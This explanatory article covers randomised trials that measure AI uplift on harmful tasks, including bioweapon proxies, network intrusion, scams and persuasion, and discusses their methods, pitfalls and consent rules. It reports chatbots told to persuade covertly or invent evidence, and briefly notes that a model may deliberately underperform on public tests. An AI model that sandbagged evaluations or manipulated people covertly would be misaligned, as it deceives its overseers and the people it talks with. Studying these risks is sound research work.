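# Experiments that introduce AI systems to measure their effect on harmful outcomes

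## What these experiments are and what they can establish

In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt biology tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use AI chatbots and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed the core tasks, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

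Researchers now use this method to study hacking, fraud and political persuasion. An experimenter deliberately introduces an AI system, sets up a comparison without it, and measures a harmful outcome in both. Experimenters usually cannot let the harm happen, so they often measure a harmless stand-in outcome, such as finishing a laboratory workflow instead of making a dangerous virus, or clicking on a dummy link instead of losing a password. The AI system, or access to it, is the treatment, and the people or cases without it are the control group. If chance decides who gets the treatment, the experiment is a randomised trial.

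Many researchers call such trials "human uplift studies". Uplift is how much access to AI changes people's performance on a task, compared with a stated alternative. Usage is not settled. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that the UK AI Safety Institute associates the term with harmful tasks and bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer, because not every trial finds that AI access improves performance.

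### Why chance decides who gets the AI

Suppose a fraudster who uses an AI model cheats ten people in a week. To know what the AI contributed, we would need to know how many people the same fraudster would have cheated that week without it, which nobody can observe. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Each unit (such as a person or a computer network) has one outcome under treatment and another under control, and an observer sees at most one of them.

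Holland described two ways around the problem. In one, an experimenter assumes that a unit does not change between runs, applies the control and then the treatment, and compares the results. Nobody can prove that assumption, but it is often plausible for machines, since an engineer can restore a simulated network to a saved state and attack it again with a different tool. People cannot be reset this way, so a novice who has spent eight weeks in a laboratory without AI would bring that experience to a second run with AI.

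The other way gives up on the individual and aims at an average. Write $Y_i(1)$ for the outcome that person $i$ would have with the AI and $Y_i(0)$ for the outcome without it. For $n$ people, the average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\bigr].$$

For each person in that sum, we observe only one of the two outcomes. But the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so we only need to know the average outcome for everyone with the AI and the average for everyone without it. If people are assigned to the AI group at random, the means of the AI and control groups are unbiased estimates of these two averages. Subtracting the control group's mean from the AI group's mean then gives an estimate of the average effect.

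Take six imaginary people and their scores, out of 10, on a test of some harmful skill:

| Person | Score with AI | Score without AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| B | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| C | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| F | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Mean | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The true average effect is 1 point, but no experimenter sees the whole table. If people choose whether to use AI, and the three who are most skilled without it (B, C and D) do so, their average is 5.67 and the others' is 2.67. The apparent effect is 3 points, but most of that is skill they already had. Random assignment has 20 equally likely ways to split the six people into an AI group and a control group of three each, and the 20 resulting estimates average exactly 1. A single assignment can still give an estimate far from 1, such as 2.67 if A, B and C are all in the AI group or −0.67 if they are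 all in the control group, but estimates vary less when the groups are larger.

Choosing who gets treated can reverse the sign of the apparent effect. In a simulation in the statistics textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a treatment harms 500 patients by about half a point on average. If a doctor foresees every patient's response and treats only those the treatment won't harm, treated patients do 2.17 points better than untreated ones. If the doctor decides by coin flip instead, treated patients do 0.55 points worse, which is close to the true effect.

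In the biology trial, the success rate was 4/77 (5.2%) in the AI group and 5/76 (6.6%) in the internet group, so the estimated effect of AI access was a decrease of 1.4 percentage points. With only nine successes in total, this estimate is imprecise. At the 95% level, the data are compatible with a ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial had low statistical power, which is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if it exists.

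Because of such difficulties, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should give up hypothesis tests and aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do. Such description is useful. Hong and colleagues, for example, tracked partial progress and found the AI group ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But they could treat that lead as evidence about AI only because participants had been randomly assigned to groups. A description of AI users alone would not show how far they would have got without AI.

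The formula makes sense only if two conditions hold. One person's treatment must not change another person's outcome, and the treatment must be the same for everyone who gets it. Participants who swap tips across groups break the first condition, and a company that updates its model during the study can break the second, as practitioners told Paskov and colleagues in interviews. The effect is also relative to what the control group has, as Holland stressed, so comparing AI with a search engine and comparing AI with nothing measure different effects. Finally, the effect is an average across people who may respond differently. In the table, person A gains four points while D loses one. Where a single capable attacker could do enormous damage, people like A matter more than the average, and a trial with a hundred participants may include very few of them.

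### What the AI does in the experiment

In the biology trial, the AI helps a person who plays an attacker. The outcome is what that person manages to do, which depends on the model and on how well the person questions it and judges its answers.

In other experiments, the AI tries to influence the person it talks to. One experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and a control group by how much of a £1 study bonus people gave to Save the Children. The request to donate is a harmless stand-in for harmful ones. If such an experiment goes wrong, the participant is the one who suffers, which is seldom true when the AI is assisting them.

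An AI can also attack alone. Experiments that test this use agents, which are AI models that take actions with software tools over many steps, and the target is usually a computer system. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had several agents and ten security professionals look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines, under the university's rules for such work. An agent running on ARTEMIS, the team's own scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions), came second overall.

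That result measures relative performance. It is good evidence that an agent could rival strong professionals on this network and under this scoring rule, although the ten professionals came through referrals and calls in security communities and are not a random sample of their profession. The experiment did not randomly assign which attackers got an agent or which networks faced one, so it cannot estimate how many more break-ins a population of networks would suffer if attackers had such agents. An experimenter would need to make that random assignment and count the break-ins with and without agents.

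### Laboratory, survey and field

In a laboratory, the experimenter controls the equipment and the surroundings. Hong and colleagues could supply the laptops and block AI sites on the control group's machines, which would be hard to do in people's homes. A survey experiment is a randomised trial inside an online questionnaire, with recruited and usually paid participants. It can reach thousands of people quickly, but they talk to the AI because the researchers tell them to. A field experiment runs where the behaviour normally occurs, and people are free to ignore the AI or talk to it about something else.

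*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views for eight weeks and moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 21. The 3,160 participants were randomly assigned, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Most survey experiments on AI persuasion assign people to an openly persuasive conversation, which they would be free to avoid when using a chatbot in daily life. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies.

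A study has internal validity if the AI, and nothing else, explains the difference between its groups, and external validity if the result carries over to other people and circumstances. Laboratory experiments tend to be strong on internal validity and field experiments on external validity. A study also needs construct validity, which means that the measured outcome captures the thing of interest. Kelly and colleagues write that without it, a study may show that scores rose with AI but is not credible evidence that people became more capable. Moving from the laboratory to the field does not by itself fix a poor outcome measure.

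Rules on human research apply in all of these settings. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve research on people. Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part after researchers have explained the study and its risks. In a debriefing, researchers tell participants afterwards what they did and why, and correct any false beliefs they created. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a small persuasion study, had all of these safeguards. A university ethics committee approved the protocol, and 24 people gave consent and argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset. Before the third of four conversations, the researchers told them that the headset would pass their pulse and pupil width to the chatbot, and debriefed them at the end.

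### Benchmarks, red-teaming and incident records

Most evidence about dangerous AI comes from methods that are cheaper than trials with human participants, such as benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score a model, usually without a person using it. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on every new model and easily compare the scores. Trials with human participants take longer. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

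Benchmarks don't measure what people do with a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) raises the objection that static tests cannot capture harms that emerge over a long exchange, and that a model may deliberately underperform on a public test. An earlier paper, *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), adds that such tests assume every user has the same experience. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI access raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. In a separate laboratory study, novices completed no more of the core work with AI than without. The two studies differ in more than the setting, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a written test does not measure practical skills such as keeping cells alive for weeks.

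In cybersecurity, a benchmark can be wrong in the other direction. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two scaffolds, ARTEMIS and CyAgent, and got nearly the same score on a standard set of hacking puzzles (48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent). On the live network, the ARTEMIS version outperformed half of the professionals and the CyAgent version came last. These results come from one network and very few runs, but anyone who had seen only the puzzle scores would have expected no difference.

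Red-teaming means probing a model for bad outputs by any method testers can think of. It is better than a trial with ordinary users for finding the worst case, because one success proves that the output is possible, while a trial might never come across it. But a dangerous answer is not itself a harm, and obtaining one does not show whether a novice could act on it or could have found the same information with a search engine. Paskov and colleagues also note that red-teaming often lacks the controlled structure needed for a reliable causal estimate.

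Records of real incidents cover attackers with real motives and victims with real losses, which an experiment can only imitate. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published reports of attackers using their models, and Lin and colleagues cite these reports as a reason to distrust low benchmark scores. Such records show that a kind of misuse happens and how people carry it out. They have no control group, so they cannot show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI, and they include only the incidents that somebody noticed.

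Experiments and records disagree most about persuasion. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) contrasts the many studies in which AI out-argues human experts with the lack of any evidence of such persuasion outside them, and concludes that the ability does not carry over to the real world. The missing evidence alone would not prove this, since people who don't notice that a chatbot has swayed them have no reason to report it. A randomised field experiment can detect an effect that its subjects never notice, and the 1-point shift that Kalla measured makes Tadepalli's conclusion more plausible, at least for one economic policy over eight weeks.

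## Choosing a comparison group and keeping it intact

An effect is measured relative to what the control group has, so experimenters should choose that group to suit the decision the trial will inform. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, a model reaches the second of three risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A trial for that decision needs a control group with search engines and textbooks but no modern chatbot. If the company wants to know what a new model would add to one the public already has, the control group needs access to the older model.

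| What the control group gets | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Does AI help people beyond what they already know? |
| Internet search | What does AI add to what anyone can look up? |
| A static text, such as a manual | Does talking to the AI help, or only the information it provides? |
| An active control, such as a chat with an AI about a neutral topic | Does the content of the AI's messages matter, or would any session with an AI do the same? |
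| An older AI | What would releasing the new model change? |
| A human expert's help | Can AI replace a skilled helper? |

In a hypothetical trial, 40% of novices with AI complete a harmful task, compared with 25% of those with internet search and 45% of those with a human tutor. The uplift from AI is 15 percentage points relative to search (a ratio of 1.6) and −5 points relative to the tutor. The search comparison suits questions about lone amateurs, who rarely have a tutor, while the tutor comparison suits questions about groups that already employ experts.

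The same reversal occurs in real data. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI scored 27.7% on a virology test, compared with 5.1% for novices with internet search and 22.2% for experts without AI. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, below the experts (32.5%) and far below AI models working alone (49.2%). The comparison with experts describes a gap and does not estimate an effect of AI, because nobody can randomly assign people to be experts and these experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

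In one task in that study, everyone received the published paper that describes the method they needed. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference well within chance. The researchers suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the paper, which nobody had to do. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this is weak evidence about AI. It is still a good reason to check how much help a control group's materials already provide.

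OpenAI's rule about 2021 tools is hard to follow literally, and so is a similar standard Anthropic has used, "2023 level online resources". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations that includes advice from people who run uplift studies, points out that search engines now contain AI features and websites carry AI-written text. Experimenters can block some search engines and sites, but they cannot recreate the internet of an earlier year.

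Updating the control group brings a different risk, that small increases will add up unnoticed. Suppose each of four successive models adds 4 points over the one before. A company that always compares a new model with its predecessor will measure four small effects but never the total of 16 points. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. A trial with two control groups, one with search and one with the previous model, would measure both the latest increase and the total. With 150 participants, though, it would have 50 people per group instead of 75, so its estimates would be less precise.

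The AI should be the only difference between the treatment and control groups. Kelly and colleagues advise giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group. Otherwise, researchers may credit the AI with a benefit that came from a better website or a more structured way of working.

### What practitioners say goes wrong

Published uplift studies often leave out what went wrong. To learn about these problems, Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. Six were about biology, and seven concerned worst-case misuse in some way. Samples ranged from fewer than 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Three of the studies will probably never be made public, for commercial or security reasons.

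The team sorted the problems into nine challenges and rated each from 1 (a familiar trial problem that AI makes worse) to 3 (a problem that comes from AI itself).

| Challenge | Rating | Main remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks are unrealistic or cover few routes to harm | 1 | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Ordinary tools contain AI, so no control group is obvious | 2 | Agreed conventions for control groups |
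| The people of most interest are hard to recruit | 1 | Studies of products that companies launch in phases |
| Skill with AI varies and grows | 2 | Measuring skill, training participants, balancing groups |
| The model changes during the study | 3 | Fixed model versions |
| The control group gets AI, or tips from people who have it | 2 | Blocking, monitoring, separating groups, amnesty questions |
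| Participants know whether they have AI | 2 | Blinded assessors and analysts |
| Reports omit important details | 1 | Fuller disclosure to selected readers |
| Results are hard to compare across models and years | 1 | Shared conventions, fixed model versions |

Researchers can also pilot a study with AI agents before recruiting people, or correct for problems when they analyze the data. Each remedy applies to several challenges.

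The interviewees were recruited partly through referrals, 14 of the 16 worked at American institutions, and only one worked at an AI company. Their accounts are good evidence that these problems occur, but they don't show how often the problems occur or how much they distort results. The team did not test the remedies.

### When the control group uses AI

People in the control group of an AI trial can open a chatbot at home, a problem researchers call contamination. It is less common in drug trials because the control group can seldom get the drug elsewhere.

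Return to the invented trial, and suppose that 20% of the search group secretly use AI and get its full benefit. The group's success rate rises from 25% to 28%, because 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 40 = 28, and the measured gap falls from 15 points to 12. More generally, let $u$ be the share of the AI group that uses AI and $c$ the share of the control group that does. If AI has the same average effect on all these users, and the assignment itself changes nothing else, then

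$$\text{measured gap} = (u - c) \times \text{effect of using AI}.$$

The gap also shrinks if some people in the AI group don't use the AI. If only 90% of that group use it, the gap is 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 points.

The results alone can't reveal contamination, because a contaminated control group does better than expected, which looks the same as an AI that helps little. Experimenters need separate evidence of which tools each participant used. This can come from device logs, network logs or an amnesty question, which lets participants admit after the study, without losing pay, that they broke the rules. Participants' writing can also offer a hint. In the novice study, answers from the AI condition were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists. A control participant who writes like that may have had help, but it may also be their usual style.

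Excluding control participants who admit using AI, as some practitioners recommend, can make the estimate worse. Suppose AI raises everyone's success rate by 15 percentage points, but the 20% who cheat are weaker participants who would succeed only 5% of the time without it, compared with 30% for the rest of the group. With the cheats included, the control group's success rate is 28% and the gap is 12 points, as before. Without them, the rate is 30% and the gap is 10 points, because the AI group still includes its own weaker participants. Kelly and colleagues recommend an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone in the groups to which they were randomly assigned. As a check, researchers can then estimate the effect on people who followed their assignment. Here, dividing 12 by 0.8 gives the correct 15 points, but only if the 20% figure is accurate.

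It is better to keep control participants from using AI than to correct for their use afterward. The novice study told them to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and logged every use of the models on its own platform, but the researchers could not detect chatbot use on a participant's phone. They argued that cheating was unlikely because most people doing the written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers. That is reasonable, but low stakes make participants less like real attackers. As *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, real attackers are often highly motivated, and bonuses that would imitate their motivation also reward cheating. Blocking AI is more reliable than relying on low stakes, though 4 of the 76 control participants in Hong and colleagues' study still reported occasional use despite a block.

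Participants can also share what they learned from the AI with the comparison group. Experimenters can reduce this by scheduling the groups at different times, recruiting people who don't know each other, or randomly assigning whole teams instead of individuals. Ten participants in the novice study alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it. This keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, but participants may use something they learned from the AI in the next task without it, which would make the AI look less useful than it is.

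Researchers can also lose part of a control group because people refuse to be in it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in a study of programmers' productivity, and it can arise in the same way in studies of harm. The 57 developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Others refused to take part at all because they did not want to work without AI, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed.

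The missing tasks and people were probably those for which AI helps most, so the estimate of AI's benefit is probably too low. AI appeared to shorten tasks by 18% for developers from METR's earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, but neither result ruled out AI making no difference. METR treats these figures as very weak evidence. It is considering shorter sessions with higher pay, or tasks that the researchers choose. It could also have each developer work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks but might drive away more developers. In misuse trials, researchers usually set the tasks, which avoids part of this problem, but control participants can still decline to join or drop out. If the groups differ in how many people drop out or how much work is left unfinished, the comparison may be biased.

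### When the model changes

Unlike a pill, a commercial AI model can change halfway through a trial, and its provider may not announce it. One of Paskov's interviewees was designing a cybersecurity study when a model that had readily run code and installed tools began refusing more often, though its name stayed the same. The team could no longer access the earlier version.

How much an update damages the experiment depends on who gets which version. If everybody in the AI group gets the update on the same day, random assignment still protects the comparison, but the result describes a changing system over a particular period. If people start at different times, some may work mostly with the old version and others with the new. For example, if the old version would raise the success rate to 40% and a more cautious update would raise it only to 30%, a group split evenly between them would average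 35%, which matches neither version.

A model update can appear as a sudden shift in the AI group's results but not the control group's, or as a rise in refusals in the chat logs. Both are easy to miss in a small study. The best remedy is a fixed version of the model that the provider promises to keep available until the study ends, with an identifier that researchers can record. Without one, researchers can send the model the same test questions every week and look for changes in the answers. They could also use a model whose weights they can download and keep.

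Fixing the model version is not always right, however, because an attacker would switch to a better model as soon as it came out. The novice study added Claude Opus 4 halfway through for this reason. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. Adding new models makes sense when a study measures what people could do with the best AI available at the time, but a study meant to inform a decision about one particular model needs to use that model unchanged throughout.

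### When participants know which group they are in

Drug trials give the control group a dummy pill, but there is no placebo for a conversation with a capable AI. Participants in most uplift trials therefore know whether they have the AI, which can change how they behave. Kelly and colleagues describe two opposite reactions in control groups. People may work harder to prove they can keep up, which shrinks the gap between the groups, or get discouraged and stop trying, which widens it. In the AI group, the novelty of the tool may raise effort for a while.

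Records of effort help tell these apart. If control participants spend less and less time on their tasks, or drop out more often than the AI group, discouragement is a plausible cause. An early lead for the AI group that fades over several weeks suggests novelty, although the control group could also be catching up through practice. A single short session cannot distinguish novelty from a lasting benefit.

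Experimenters can blind the people who judge the results more easily than they can blind the participants. An assessor who hopes or fears that AI is dangerous may let that influence how they mark an ambiguous answer. Kelly and colleagues therefore recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the answers from both groups together, and checking that different assessors agree. Blinding works well when the product is a laboratory sample, as in Hong and colleagues' trial. It works less well for written plans, because assessors may recognize AI-assisted text. Blinding assessors also doesn't remove the effect of participants' own expectations.

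Whether those expectations are a flaw depends on the trial's purpose. A real attacker with a chatbot also knows they have it, and may attempt something because the chatbot makes it seem possible. If the aim is to predict what happens when people get access, that added confidence is part of the effect. It can distort the results when the aim is to compare the abilities of two models, but researchers can limit this by giving the control group the older model behind an identical screen and not telling participants which model they are using.

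### When skill with AI varies and grows

Giving someone access to an AI model does not ensure that they benefit much from it. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI might show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use the tools. In the novice study, the AI models often did better alone than participants did when using them, which suggests that participants were not drawing out the best answers or did not recognise them. Many of the practitioners who advised on *STREAM (ChemBio)* noted that AI groups often use the tools less than researchers expect. Participants may not realise, for instance, that they can upload photographs of their experiments. Others may rely so heavily on the AI that they neglect the internet.

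When participants differ in AI skill, results in the AI group vary more, and people with more AI experience may do better. Chance can also put more of the experienced users in one group, especially in a small trial. Researchers can guard against this imbalance by measuring AI skill first, then randomising the more and less experienced participants separately. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing whether AI helps skilled users more than unskilled ones takes about four times as many people as testing the average effect. Few trials near the median size of 110 participants could recruit that many.

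Training can bring everyone to a minimum level of skill with the AI tool. It should come before random assignment and include the control group, as it did in Hong and colleagues' trial. If only the AI group is trained, its members may also learn something about biology or hacking from the lesson, and the measured effect of AI will include that gain. But training the control group teaches people to use a tool that they must then avoid.

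A trial of untrained people estimates what they can do with AI now, but a company about to release a model also needs to know what they will do after a few years of practice. Paskov and colleagues heard that readers often confuse these two questions. Training participants well gives some idea of the later risk, but it cannot reproduce habits and techniques that nobody has developed yet, so the results can still become outdated.

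### Students in place of attackers

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists and are unlikely to recruit professional criminals, so they use students or professionals and have to decide which features of an attacker matter most. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* assumes that most laboratory uplift studies will use college students who are already motivated and familiar with AI. Some organisations test their own employees or people with security clearances. These participants may have more technical skill than many attackers, and colleagues may help each other when the study is meant to measure individuals.

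The direction of this bias is hard to predict. Students may use AI better than a typical attacker, which would exaggerate uplift, but they may also give up sooner, and a persistent attacker might get more out of the same model over months. Matching participants on education and AI experience only partly solves the problem, because a student in a supervised laboratory doesn't have an attacker's motives or fear of arrest. The phased launches in the table above would avoid recruitment. If a company releases a product in some regions before others for technical reasons, researchers can compare real users in both, including people who would never volunteer for a study. But serious attacks are so rare that this comparison would be more informative about common harms such as fraud.

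The task also has to represent the real activity being studied. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity experiment said of its simulated environment, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" But researchers usually have to narrow the task to make a trial possible. For example, a laboratory may be able to afford equipment for only one of several techniques that achieve the same result, so every participant has to use that one. Researchers also have to choose between studying one step closely and asking participants to complete a whole project with few instructions.

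Restricting participants to one technique can hide uplift that comes from AI directing them to a better one. Suppose one technique works for 25% of novices, with or without AI, and another works for 40%, but few novices would find it by themselves. A trial that makes everyone use the first technique will show no uplift. If the AI would have pointed people to the second, the true uplift could be as much as 15 percentage points. A clear positive result with one technique shows that AI can help someone use it, but a null result doesn't rule out uplift through other techniques. Ruling that out takes trials of the alternatives, or at least one trial in which participants may choose their own method.

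## What consent rules allow and how harm is replaced by a stand-in

When the AI acts on the participant, experimenters often need to withhold information, because people who know that a chatbot has been told to mislead them will read its messages differently. Research ethics limits both what experimenters may hide and what they may do to people who don't know what is being hidden. A novice attempting a laboratory task, by contrast, can know everything about the study and still find the task hard.

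### What researchers owe participants

In the United States, these limits rest on the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. The abuses the commission had in mind included the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from disadvantaged Black men to observe untreated syphilis. The commission set out three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people choose what happens to them, which is the basis of informed consent. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm and to weigh risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research, and rules out choosing people merely because they are easy to reach or manipulate.

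Consent must also be voluntary, and the commission warned that excessive rewards can undermine it. This limits how far a misuse trial can use cash to imitate a criminal's motives.

The commission accepted that telling participants everything can ruin a study. Researchers may withhold some information if the study truly requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate. They may never hide a risk to win someone's cooperation, and they must answer direct questions about the research truthfully. That last duty is harder to apply to AI, because participants may ask the chatbot whether it is trying to persuade them, and some experimenters instruct the model not to admit it. The commission wrote for human investigators and never had to decide whether a chatbot's reply counts as the researcher's own.

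The binding US regulation is *Protection of Human Subjects*, which researchers call the Common Rule. It covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, so an AI company that pays for its own trial may fall outside it. Before anyone takes part, researchers must tell them that the study is research and explain its purpose, length and procedures. They must also describe foreseeable risks and benefits, say how far they will keep records confidential, and make clear that people may refuse or stop without penalty. The consent form must begin with the facts most likely to matter to someone deciding whether to join.

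These duties protect participants far more than the wider public. When an ethics board weighs risks under the Common Rule, it should leave out the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. If a researcher plans to publish a prompt that makes a model write excellent scam messages, someone other than the board has to judge the danger that criminals will copy it.

### From full disclosure to none

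Suppose researchers want to test whether a chatbot can talk people out of supporting a housing policy. With full disclosure, they tell participants beforehand that the chatbot will argue against the policy and has instructions to change their minds. Of the options described here, only this one suits a study with more than minimal risk, but it can't measure effects that depend on participants not knowing what the chatbot is trying to do.

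With partial disclosure, researchers tell participants that the study is about conversations with AI and that some features will be explained afterwards. Under the Common Rule, this is an alteration of consent, which a review board may approve under the same conditions as a full waiver. If the board approves, researchers can leave out a required item such as the study's purpose. They must still tell people whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part, so they can't easily hide something that would lead many to refuse.

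Researchers have more freedom when participants have agreed to be misled. The Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" on adults from most of its requirements. These interventions must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to do significant lasting harm, and the researchers must have no reason to expect that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. The study must also meet one of three privacy conditions. A study that deceives participants about its nature or purposes is exempt only if they agreed beforehand to be unaware of them or misled about them.

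SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, explains in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that the exemption for these interventions is meant for studies in which a board's review would add little protection. In an example from its guidance, which the University of California, Santa Barbara reproduces, customers agree to a study that includes deception and then encounter one of two common tipping policies.

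A chatbot that promotes a conspiracy theory is a harder case than a tipping policy. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. An ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) deemed the experiments exempt. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. The warning did not mention that the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence in three of the four experiments. Anyone who calls such an intervention benign has to show that the false beliefs don't last.

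A waiver removes the need for consent altogether. A board may grant one only if the study carries no more than minimal risk, researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and participants get relevant information afterwards whenever appropriate. If the study uses identifiable data, researchers must also need the data in that form. Under the American rule, an experiment like the University of Zurich's covert test of AI-written comments on Reddit would need a waiver because it involves people who never signed up for a study.

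Minimal risk means risk no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. Scam emails and persuasive chatbots are now part of daily life, so a researcher could reasonably argue that a single dummy email adds no risk. The same argument is weaker for weeks of covert influence or for a model with its safeguards removed.

Psychologists also have a professional code, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). According to a summary of the profession's rules by the reference publisher EBSCO, psychologists may deceive people only when the study requires it, and must debrief them as soon as possible. The code itself forbids them to deceive people about research that can reasonably be expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. That rule could prohibit a hidden attempt to terrify someone,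 but probably not a hidden argument about housing.

### Real-world testing in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains a separate consent rule for companies that test products. According to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024), Article 60 lets providers test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions without joining a regulatory sandbox, a testing scheme supervised by a public authority. The article originally covered the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems used in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment, and systems meant to influence elections or voting behaviour.

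Providers must obtain freely given consent before the test. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, they must first explain the test's nature and objectives and any inconvenience it may cause. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, these rules leave little room for the deception or consent waivers that American review boards can approve.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, according to the current wording of Article 2(8) in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company can therefore study an unreleased chatbot in its own laboratory without following the Act, but the Act applies if the company tests the chatbot on the public.

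The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, widened the range of systems that companies may test. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* reports that real-world testing is no longer confined to systems listed in Annex III. A new *Article 60a* also lets member states permit tests of high-risk AI in products under Section B of the Act's Annex I, which includes motor vehicles. These tests are meant to verify that a system meets the Act's requirements. Academics who study whether a chatbot already on the market can mislead people have a different purpose, so data protection law and their university's ethics board are likely to matter more to them than Articles 60 and 61.

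### What stands in for harm

Even when participants consent to a study knowing all the risks, an ethics board has to find those risks reasonable in relation to the benefits, and researchers have to minimise them. Participants also cannot consent for other people. Someone might willingly post a conspiracy theory online for a study, but the people who read it would not have agreed to take part. For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues had participants write mock posts instead of real ones and say how likely they would be to share them.

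| Harm | Stand-in | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| A victim loses money to a scam | A click on a dummy link | Whether the person would go on to pay, and how much |
| A novice makes a dangerous virus | Harmless laboratory steps | Difficulties specific to the pathogen, and the need for secrecy |
| An intruder shuts down a hospital's computers | Access to a network whose owner has given permission | The damage, and how staff respond in an emergency |
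| Voters choose a different candidate | A rating of support on a 0 to 100 scale | Whether the change lasts and affects a vote |
| A falsehood spreads online | A mock post and a stated intention to share it | Readers' reactions, and the risk to the poster's reputation |
| A dishonest adviser costs a client their savings | A choice about a small study bonus, as in Google DeepMind's small-stakes tasks | How people behave when they could lose a great deal |

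Many stand-ins are early steps on the way to the harm. A change in such a step predicts the change in harm only if the AI doesn't also affect the later steps. Suppose 10% of people who receive an ordinary scam email click on its link, and 30% of those then enter a password, or 3% of all recipients. An AI-written version gets 20% to click, but more of them become suspicious on the next page, and only 15% of those who click enter a password. Clicks have doubled, but the share of recipients who enter a password is still 3%. Clicks may also understate the increase in losses, for example if the AI goes on to answer a hesitant victim's questions.

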